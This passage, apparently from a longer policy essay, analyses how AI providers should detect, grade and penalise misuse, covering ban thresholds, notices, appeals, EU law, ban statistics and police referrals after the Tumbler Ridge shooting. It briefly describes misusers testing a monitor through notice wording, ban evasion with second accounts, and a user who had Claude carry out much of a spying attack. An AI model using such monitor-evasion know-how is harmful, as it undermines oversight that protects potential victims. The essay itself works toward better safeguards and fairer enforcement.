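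The provider also chooses the values of B and C, and it has incentives to choose them badly. Wrongly banning a customer on a free account costs it almost nothing, while a disaster linked to its model could ruin it. It would help to have outsiders review the values, particularly people from the professions that the provider's monitors flag most.

### Grading how serious the misuse is

To estimate B, a provider has to judge how much harm the user could do with the model's help. The best public evidence suggests that easily counted measures, such as how many attack methods the user asked about, are a poor guide to this, though investigators are tempted to rely on them.

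Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user had done against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues add up three parts:

- up to 35 points for the threat, which includes how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection;
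- up to 35 for how much the model could help with the harm, and whether the user reached it through a tool that can automate actions;
- up to 30 for the actual or potential consequences.

The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score, at 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The user's skill correlated about as weakly, at 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the score itself. The least skilled users now ask for about 16 techniques on average, nearly as many as the 20 that the most skilled ask for, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

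The stage of the attack was more informative. Most of the users wanted help with preparation, and 67% had the model write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. They averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The user with the maximum score of 100 was behind a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. That user used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users, but had built a system in which Claude carried out much of the attack by itself.

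These results support grading misuse by how close it comes to live action against a victim and how much of the work the model does. But the study cannot show that the score separates guilty users from innocent ones, because Anthropic had already banned everyone in it. It also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The researchers did not compare the scores with the damage victims suffered, so a high score shows what Anthropic finds worrying rather than what caused harm.

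The researchers add the three parts instead of multiplying them so that a case still stands out when one part is missing. They give the example of an inexperienced person who accidentally produces a working attack program while experimenting. That person could get up to 65 points with no harmful intent, which is more than the average for people breaking into networks. Adding is sensible for deciding which cases investigators should open first, but using the same total to choose a penalty would be a serious mistake, because a penalty for intended harm has no basis without intent. This is why the rule for choosing a response multiplies B by p.

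### What the record changes

A user's record affects the choice partly because it shows which responses have already failed. Suppose a user has ignored a clear warning about the same conduct, so that another would avert only 5 units of harm instead of 20. A warning is then never the best response, and rerouting becomes better than doing nothing at 14.3% confidence. The threshold for a ban stays at 55.6%, because the failed warning isn't evidence about whether rerouting would work. If rerouting has failed too, and would now avert 30 units instead of 60, the threshold for a ban falls to 41.7%, though a ban still requires a finding.

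This gives the provider a reason to impose a harsher penalty without treating the user as a worse person. The provider should not use a past strike to justify the harsher penalty if it already needed that strike to establish the new violation.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has a rule on repeated misuse that combines most of these considerations. Under Article 23, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, an online platform must suspend people who frequently post "manifestly illegal content". It has to warn them first, and the suspension must last for a reasonable time. The platform must assess each case individually and consider at least four things:

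- how many illegal items the person posted in a given period;
- what proportion of everything they posted this was;
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were;
- what the person intended, where the platform can identify it.

The last condition is realistic, because intent often stays unclear. The Act's preamble also lets platforms take stricter measures over content connected with serious crimes, so the warning need not always come first.

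Article 23 covers online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. The European Parliament gives social media and marketplaces as examples, and most small companies are exempt. A private conversation with an AI model is not spread to the public, so the article would not ordinarily apply to it. The article could apply to a part of an AI service where users publish things, such as a public image gallery. A provider can still borrow the four factors for everything else, with the change that a request for dangerous help may be serious misuse even if the content is legal.

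### Deciding the three cases

The probabilities in these decisions are invented, and a real provider would have to estimate them from its own data.

The security student asked how attackers take over accounts on a shared wireless network. When the model refused, the student pasted in a course assignment about two practice machines. Many people study this subject, and the explanation fits the narrower request. At a probability of 2%, even a warning would do more harm than good. The model should help with the practice machines, and the provider should record no strike.

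If the student then asks how to run the attack unnoticed in a café, the probability might rise to 30%. The provider should reroute further requests like this, and the model should ask whose accounts are involved. If the student next pastes in strangers' login data and asks how to use it, a reviewer can make a finding. At 90%, a ban is the best option in the table, but the table's values are averages. A student caught early is more likely to stop than a career criminal, so milder responses avert more harm than usual. A suspension with a clear explanation is probably enough for a first violation.

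The novelist asked how much of a poison would kill a 70-kilo man. A killing is severe harm, so the larger values of B apply, but people who write about poisoning far outnumber people who plan one. At one chance in 5,000 that the novelist is planning a killing, the provider should do nothing to the account. The model can still decline to give the dose and suggest "a few drops" instead, since that decision affects only one answer.

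Suppose the user keeps pressing for the figure, asks about heart medication and stops mentioning the book. At 5%, rerouting is worth 20.5, a warning 9 and a ban −7. A reviewer should also read the conversation soon, because a life may be at risk. If the intended victim matches a real person in the user's life, the provider should stop all help with the subject and consider a referral to the police. A ban by itself would do little to protect the victim, since the user could look up the dose elsewhere and the provider would no longer see what the user was planning.

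A mistaken ban could be especially harmful to someone who writes for a living. In *My ChatGPT account Access has been terminated. I need some help*, a South Korean novelist and cartoonist described losing an account after using it for research and fiction. The novelist blamed both their own carelessness and an error by ChatGPT, and the post doesn't show which mattered more.

The fraudster asked for a customer email, a login page and a mailing program in three separate conversations. No single request justifies a response, but a reviewer who sees all three linked in the provider's records can recognize the signs of a fraud against a bank's customers.

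The reviewer should first rule out the best innocent explanation, that a security company is testing whether a bank's staff fall for fake emails. Such a company would have a contract with the bank and a list of the bank's employees. Meanwhile, the provider should block the fourth part of the scheme, instructions for putting the page online, because a block is easy to reverse. If no sign of a contract appears and the probability reaches 95%, a ban is worth 92, rerouting 56.5 and a warning 19.

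This is the fraudster's first violation, but it is serious enough for a ban. The provider should also check linked accounts. It may also be able to warn the bank, since the ban doesn't take away the parts the fraudster already has. Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, says the company bans accounts that break its rules and shares what it has learned with partners where appropriate.

### When one person misuses a company account

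Banning a company account also harms users who did nothing wrong. Suppose one of 200 employees is using the model for fraud, and banning the company would avert 100 units of harm but cause 60 units to each of the other 199 employees, or 11,940 in total. The ban would then do more harm than it prevents, even if the provider were certain about the one employee.

The provider should therefore act against the individual if it can identify them. OpenAI's safety identifiers make this possible for developers. Inside a company, an administrator can often do it faster because they know who was using the account and whether the work had permission. OpenAI also lets organisations turn Daybreak on only for chosen employees or projects, so one person's misuse need not end everyone else's access to ordinary models.

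If the provider can't identify the person responsible, it should block the particular kind of request across the company's account before considering any wider restriction. The rest of the company can then keep working while the administrator looks for that person. OpenAI already blocks individual suspicious requests from business customers whose data it does not keep, sometimes partway through a reply.

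Restricting the whole account is justified when the company itself is the problem, for instance because criminals set it up as a front or because its managers refuse to act on repeated notices. Extreme harm can also justify a brief restriction. Some providers may want to threaten this restriction to make companies identify their users. That is reasonable if the company has had time to do so, but employees have no control over the decision. When Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can see which organisation it is and ask for a review.

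## Telling users, hearing appeals and counting mistakes

The provider suspended the security student from the previous section for pasting in strangers' login data and asking how to use it. The student needs to know what they did wrong, when they can come back, and what to do if the provider has misunderstood them. The provider also needs to know how often it misunderstands people, which it can't learn just by counting bans and appeals.

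### What a notice should contain

A useful notice to the student might read:

> On 14 May you pasted in login details that appear to belong to other people and asked how to use them. Our rules forbid using the service to get into accounts without the owner's permission. We have suspended your account until 28 May. You can still read and download your conversations. If the owners gave you permission, you can tell us here, and a person who did not make this decision will review it.

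These five sentences cover the conduct, the rule, the penalty, its length and how the student can regain access. From the last one, the student also learns which fact would change the decision, so an appeal is more likely to include it. For a permanent ban, the last sentence may instead give a date from which the user can ask the provider to reconsider.

Real notices can be vaguer. In October 2026, people in Russia began to report that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), the company's letters cited suspicious signals of a rule violation, and one of the users had been paying $200 a month for over a year. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) later reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after proving their identity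 with Russian documents. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so the reason may have been location rather than anything these people had asked. But a Russian passport doesn't prove that its holder lives in Russia, and someone living in Berlin could correct that mistake in one line if they knew it was the reason.

### Does explaining help misusers?

People can follow only the rules they know, and careless users often don't know them. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that moderators removed fewer later posts from people who had received an explanation for an earlier removal. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so a provider could automate explanations for even minor penalties. The study was observational, though, so moderators may have explained more to people who seemed likely to listen.

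Another reason is that people are more willing to accept a decision, and to obey whoever made it, if they think the process was fair, even when they lose. Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, supports this, but most of it concerns police and courts. A user who can switch to another AI model in a minute may care less about a provider's fairness.

The argument against explaining is that misusers can use the notices to test the monitor, changing one detail at a time to see which version triggers a warning. If the notices included the monitor's score, misusers could also see whether each change was helping.

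The fraudster from the earlier sections already knows that the emails and the login page were for a fraud, so they would learn little from a notice that gives this as the reason they lost the account. If the notice also said that the provider had linked two of their accounts through the same laptop, they would buy another laptop to avoid being linked that way again.

A provider can therefore safely disclose the rule, the date, the messages that broke it, the penalty and whether a person reviewed the case. It should withhold the score that triggers a flag, the words or patterns that raised the score, and the signals that link accounts. The messages are the hardest to decide on, because naming all three of the fraudster's conversations reveals that the provider compares conversations. The provider should still name them, because a company testing a bank's staff would need to know which requests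 to explain, and providers already say publicly that they look for patterns over time.

The timing of a notice also affects how much a misuser learns about the monitor. A refusal comes at once and applies to one message, so the user can narrow down what triggered it. A warning about the account can wait until the end of the day and cover everything the user sent, which makes it harder to tell which wording set off the monitor. A suspended user needs the reason immediately, but they can no longer use that account to test the monitor.

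### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes much of this a legal duty for the services it covers. Under Article 14, a provider's terms must describe how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review, and the provider must enforce those terms with regard for users' rights. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* accordingly disclose that the company uses both automated systems and human review, and refer users to its complaint procedures.

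Article 17, which Prighter reproduces, applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a host suspends or closes an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. The statement must include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts;
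- the facts the host relied on;
- whether automated systems found the content or helped to make the decision;
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The statement need only be as precise as reasonably possible, but it must give the user enough detail to challenge the decision. A statement that cites only "suspicious signals" would hardly meet that standard. Hosts don't have to provide a statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

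Articles 20 and 21, like Article 23, apply only to online platforms. For at least six months after a decision, a platform must let the user complain free of charge, and it can't use automated systems alone to decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that using such a body costs the user little or nothing and that they can still go to court.

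Outside review has worked poorly for closed accounts so far. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one certified body, which handles disputes with six social media services and makes non-binding decisions. In the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. People sent it more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and over 5,000 were eligible, but the platforms supplied the necessary content for fewer than 150. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review. When a platform sends nothing, the centre finds for the user by default, but the user doesn't necessarily get the account back.

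An AI provider would have the same problem if it deleted a conversation and kept only the monitor's score. A provider that wants its bans upheld in outside review should therefore keep the relevant messages until the appeal period ends, and ask the user's permission before sharing them with the reviewer.

### Whether these duties cover chatbots

Nobody has settled how much of a chatbot the Act covers. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it has to store users' prompts to hold a conversation. They cite an opposing view from Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who argue that the model, not the user, writes the text that matters. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide the prompts, as well as the instructions for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people can build and share publicly.

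They also accept that private prompts don't reach the public, so this part of ChatGPT isn't an online platform, although public custom GPTs are. If they are right, a user whose account OpenAI closed over a private conversation could demand a statement of reasons, but only a user who lost an account over a public custom GPT could also demand outside dispute settlement.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the monthly users of ChatGPT's search features at 185.6 million. The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks and undergo independent audits. It doesn't settle whether Article 17 applies, because the Act doesn't state whether search engines are hosting services. Vermeulen and Lemoine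 (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, also think it is uncertain whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They expect the new duties to start in January 2027, while MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of November 2026.

Companies differ in how they apply the EU Digital Services Act to their services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT as well as its search features, and states that users may challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies the Act to only some aspects of Claude.ai, and Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits outside dispute settlement to services that count as online platforms.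 A provider could avoid most of this uncertainty by giving every banned user an Article 17 statement of reasons, since it needs the same facts to justify the ban internally.

### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a "similarly significant" way. According to National Law Review, exceptions apply if, for example, the person consents or a contract makes the decision necessary. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to step in, and can contest the decision.

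The EU's highest court, the CJEU, first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments. It argued that it made no decisions itself because lenders used its scores to make their own. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract.

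The ruling most clearly affects an AI provider that buys misuse scores from another company and bans people largely because of them. It also suggests that a court might treat bans recommended by an in-house monitor as automated too if a reviewer approves every one, because that reviewer adds no judgment.

In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whose accounts it had deactivated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). It was a default judgment, so the court had heard no defence from Uber.

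In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber notified drivers it had found them guilty, without any personal contact, and that they lost a large part of their income. Uber called the decisions final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court found that software alone had made the decisions, because human involvement was little more than a formality. It also held that Uber couldn't rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain them, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). When Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties.

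In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €825 million for similar practices between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud and permanently remove those whose ratings stayed low. Uber is appealing, and told Sterling that its policies include human review (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

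It is unclear whether losing access to a chatbot is as significant as losing a job. Someone who uses a free account for recipes can move to another service the same day. A freelance translator who keeps all her client work in one account might miss deadlines and lose income, so a court could well treat an automatic permanent ban on that account as more serious. Rerouting one request is probably not significant enough to count. Since a provider seldom knows how much an account matters to its owner, the safest policy is to have every permanent ban decided by a person who can read the conversation and reject the monitor's recommendation.

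The trade-secret ruling also limits how much a provider can hide from misusers about its methods. The provider can probably justify keeping an exact threshold secret, but it would struggle to justify withholding the facts that led to a ban.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The latest figures, released in July (Anthropic, 2026), are sharply higher than those released in January (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes two earlier half-years, the first from Anthropic (2025). The percentages are calculated from the published totals.

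| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

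Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals almost 25-fold. Neither 0.37% nor 10.6% measures the share of these accounts that Anthropic wrongly banned.

The 0.37% includes only mistakes that someone appealed and Anthropic admitted. Suppose every reversal corrected a real mistake and Anthropic missed none among the appeals. Then there were 84,000 wrongful bans (0.7% of the total) if half of all wrongly banned users appealed, and 420,000 (3.7%) if only a tenth did. Nobody outside the company can tell which estimate is closer to the truth. Some people may have been unable to appeal, since Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account to reach the form.

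The 10.6% covers only people who chose to appeal, and they are not typical of everyone who lost an account. A user who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a criminal with many spare accounts, so the share is too high as an estimate for all bans. However, a reviewer who rejects an honest user's appeal makes a second mistake, which the figures don't include. A reversal may also be leniency towards someone who did break a rule.

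The totals also include many bans unrelated to harmful intent. Anthropic closes accounts for misuse, but also for breaking its terms of service and for signing up from unsupported countries. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for the bans, while the two 2026 reports also list violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. If the company began counting more kinds of ban, the totals aren't fully comparable across periods.

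One large group of bans can distort the overall reversal rate. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes that software had created in bulk, and nobody appealed those bans. All 42,000 reversals would then have come from the other 1.4 million bans, a reversal rate of 3% for that group. The rise in successful appeals could reflect more mistakes, a single faulty rule that Anthropic later corrected for thousands of people at once, or more careful handling of appeals. It would help a great deal if the company published the figures separately for each ban reason and stated how many bans a person had reviewed beforehand.

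Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI's European report counts some warnings as suspensions of service, so a provider that often warned people could look harsher than one that banned them without warning.

### Better ways to measure mistakes and effects

A provider can estimate its error rate by having a second group of reviewers check a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. These reviewers shouldn't see the monitor's score or the first decision, and the sample should include some accounts that the first reviewers cleared, so that the second group can't assume every account is guilty. If they reject 30 of 1,000 bans, the estimated error rate is 3%, though with sampling error the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. The provider should sample each kind of ban separately, because an average across fraud, fake accounts and fiction could hide a high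 error rate in one of them.

Blind review measures how often reviewers disagree, which isn't quite the same as how often they are wrong, because two reviewers who both misunderstand security work will agree. It also raises an ethical problem because more strangers read private conversations, many of them from people who did nothing wrong. Removing names and limiting the sample reduce this intrusion. The provider must reinstate anyone it finds it has wrongly banned.

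A provider can use the randomised warnings described earlier to test whether explanations help honest users more than they help misusers. One group's notice would only name the rule, while another's would also identify the message that triggered the warning. The provider would then count repeat violations and how many people returned with a disguised version of the same request. Detecting a fall in repeat violations from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 people per group, which a large provider could find quickly for common violations. Because the test would disadvantage innocent people who receive the less helpful notice, everyone should get enough information to appeal, and no group should receive less than the law requires.

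Delayed enforcement shows what flagged users do if the provider leaves them alone. Suppose a monitor flags accounts that seem to be producing fake product reviews. The provider could suspend a random half of them at once and wait two weeks before acting on the rest. Some users in the delayed group might turn out to be shop owners drafting replies to real customers, false positives that immediate suspension would have hidden. If the provider follows both groups for long enough, it can also see whether users suspended early misuse the service less after they return.

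During the delay, however, other people may suffer harm the provider could have prevented. Delaying enforcement is acceptable only where the harm is small and reversible, and the model should keep refusing requests that break the rules. Delaying action against the fraudster would be indefensible, because victims could lose their savings. The method therefore yields no evidence about the most dangerous kinds of misuse, where providers are most likely to act on weak evidence.

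Outside audits are useful because a provider has little incentive to look hard for its own mistakes. Auditors could repeat the blind review with their own specialists, check whether the published totals are misleading, and ask to see cases from the groups that monitors flag most often. They could also open test accounts and use them as the novelist or the security student would. Any penalty on these accounts would be a confirmed mistake because the auditors know the users are innocent, which a review of real accounts can't guarantee. But scripted users only roughly resemble real ones, and tests may take up reviewers' time that real appeals need.

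Auditors would also have to read private conversations, so they need the same confidentiality rules as the provider's own staff. If the provider pays them and can replace them, they have a reason to be lenient. The audits that ChatGPT's designation requires may avoid some of these weaknesses because the law sets conditions for auditors' independence, but it is unclear whether those audits will examine bans over ordinary chats.

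## When to report a user to the police

Unlike a mistaken ban, a needless police visit can't be undone, and neither can a killing that a call to the police might have prevented. AI companies weighed these two risks mostly in private until a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitors flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees read the posts, according to press reports cited in Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm for the plaintiffs.

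OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user to the police. 1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. She injured about 25 other people before killing herself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It discovered that she had used a second account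 only when the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, and described looser criteria for referrals. OpenAI may now treat a user as an imminent risk even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under these criteria.

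OpenAI appears to have loosened the criteria some months before the letter, and so before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of old cases. A provider that lowers its threshold should apply the new one to recent cases it decided not to refer, because some of those users may still be dangerous.

### What a ban leaves undone

A ban stops the model from helping through one account. It also leaves the provider unable to monitor the user, who may be just as dangerous as before. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user came back through another account, and OpenAI didn't link the two accounts.

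OpenAI said in a December 2026 court filing that ChatGPT had refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures support OpenAI's claim that the model didn't simply go along with her. But the refusals also show that she kept asking for things the model wouldn't do, and a provider that counted refusals for each user would have had a reason to look again. The totals don't show what she asked for or how she reacted. Outsiders may soon be able to check, because a judge has ordered the release of the conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

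Reviewers should decide whether to report a user to the police separately from whether to ban them, because a ban depends on whether the user broke a rule and a referral depends on whether someone is in danger. A user who writes violent propaganda may deserve a ban without planning to hurt anyone. A man who mentions that he has bought a gun and will "sort things out" with his brother on Friday may not have asked for anything forbidden. If possible, reviewers should decide on the referral before the ban. For a day or so, the provider can block the dangerous subject and leave the rest of the account working, so that the model can still direct the user to help and reviewers can see what the user writes next. Watching the account in this way is surveillance, and it should end once the reviewers have decided.

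### What the law allows and requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from giving the government the content of customers' messages. An exception in 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8) lets a provider disclose it if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". Van Dort points out that the exception allows a report but does not require one, and that Canadian privacy law does the same. On her reading, OpenAI broke no law in either country by staying silent in June 2025.

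The exception also limits how far a provider can lower its threshold for reporting, because a reviewer's vague worry about what someone might do next year would be hard to call an emergency. The Act may not cover every AI chatbot, but a cautious company will assume that it does.

Child abuse material has its own reporting law, 18 U.S.C. 2258A. A provider that knows of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law does not require providers to search for the material. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and more for later failures.

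Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to report threats. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that hasn't happened yet but is likely to. The article doesn't require the danger to be imminent. Whether it covers a private conversation with a chatbot depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which is unsettled.

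Van Dort proposes a US reporting duty modelled on the CyberTipline. Providers would send serious threats to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. This would take the decision away from companies worried about lawsuits and publicity, and the experts could notice one person making threats on several services. But threats are much harder to recognise than known illegal images, which software can match automatically. If the law required providers to report everything their monitors flagged, the experts would receive a great many messages that were only fiction or expressions of anger.

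### The duty to warn

The best-known legal duty to act on a threat comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim as well as the police.

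Victims and families have relied on this duty in lawsuits against OpenAI, filing seven in April 2026 and 30 more in September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September, arguing that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province alleges that leaders at OpenAI rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

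In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the families' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In December, it argued that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that courts have never applied this duty to an AI company.

The analogy to therapists is weak in some ways. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess them and treats them over time. OpenAI's reviewers had only a stranger's text, and nothing made public so far shows that the user named a victim. The plaintiffs have a better argument based on what OpenAI knew. If its staff read the messages and recommended calling the police, as the province alleges, the company was doing more than storing text.

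British Columbia also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If a court accepts this, companies that look for threats could face more liability than companies that don't. A law that imposed a duty on all of them would avoid rewarding those that don't look.

In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), lawyers for a woman suing OpenAI over her former boyfriend's alleged harassment sought more than the suspension of his account. They asked the court to make OpenAI tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT again and, under certain conditions, notify the police and other potential victims named in his chats. According to the lawsuit, she had already sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and police had arrested him on charges that included bomb threats, Bloomberg Government reported. A victim's complaint can contain information missing from a chat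 log, so a provider should send such complaints straight to the people who decide whether to report users to the police.

### Canada's response

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, supported a consistent national threshold for AI companies to report users, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). The federal government took a different approach in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June.

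The bill doesn't require companies to report users to the police. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, explains that companies would have to publish any criteria they have for notifying the police and how many notifications they made. A later review would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. Geist, a law professor, favours this approach because he thinks mandatory reporting would encourage companies to watch private conversations. The bill may have some of that effect anyway. An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear duties and large fines will lead companies to monitor and disclose more. According to Geist, administrative penalties can reach 3% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater, and fines for the most serious offences can reach 5% or $20 million.

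The bill would also require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct them to a crisis service. The service must connect them to a person available at that moment, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). This is a useful step between doing nothing and calling the police, because a mistake does little harm to an innocent user. However, the interruption does nothing to protect a victim if the user closes the window. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year.

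OpenAI has added ways to contact people other than the police. When its reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, they may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April OpenAI announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. Both measures are mainly for users who are themselves at risk. A parent may be the best person to call about a troubled 15-year-old, but in Tumbler Ridge the user's first victims were members of her family.

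### How low the threshold should be

The case for a low threshold is that a death is permanent, while a referral is only a request for the police to look into the user. The police can also check things that a provider can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. OpenAI reported Darren Zhou's threats against his former girlfriend to the FBI. He was also harassing her outside the chat, and OpenAI needed the police to connect the harassment to the threats.

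One argument for a higher threshold is that killers are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 50 of them discuss a killing they will attempt this year. Reviewers refer 40 of those 50 to the police, along with one in every 100,000 of the other users. These invented error rates are very good, but the police would still receive about 1,000 mistaken referrals and only 40 correct ones.

Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the police do. If they prevent a quarter of the attacks they hear about, they stop ten and make 100 unnecessary contacts for each one. Many people would accept that if the contact were a calm conversation with an officer trained in mental health. Far fewer would if armed officers broke down doors, since some of those visits would end in injury or death. OpenAI has warned that officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person. The risk is greater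 for people the police already treat with more suspicion, and for users in countries where the police can't be trusted with a private conversation.

A low threshold may also discourage people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they can't tell anyone else. Justice William Clark raised a similar objection to therapists' duty to warn in his *Tarasoff* dissent, arguing that patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts and that violence would increase. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared US states that adopted such laws at different times and found that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This is only one study, it concerns therapists, and other changes in those states could have affected the result, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

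OpenAI's old threshold for reporting seems too high if it left a case unreported because the user hadn't set out a plan. A provider should refer a user to the police when trained reviewers believe there is a real chance of serious violence and can point to something beyond violent talk, even if no date or target is known. A duty to report every violent statement would be much worse, because most of the people reported would be harmless and the police would learn to ignore the reports.

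### What threat assessment looks for

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack, and how to stop them. It grew partly out of research on past attackers. In 2002, the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 attacks on American schools. Before 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning one. But fewer than a fifth of the attackers had directly threatened their targets. A provider that waits for an explicit threat would therefore miss many people who have given other warnings.

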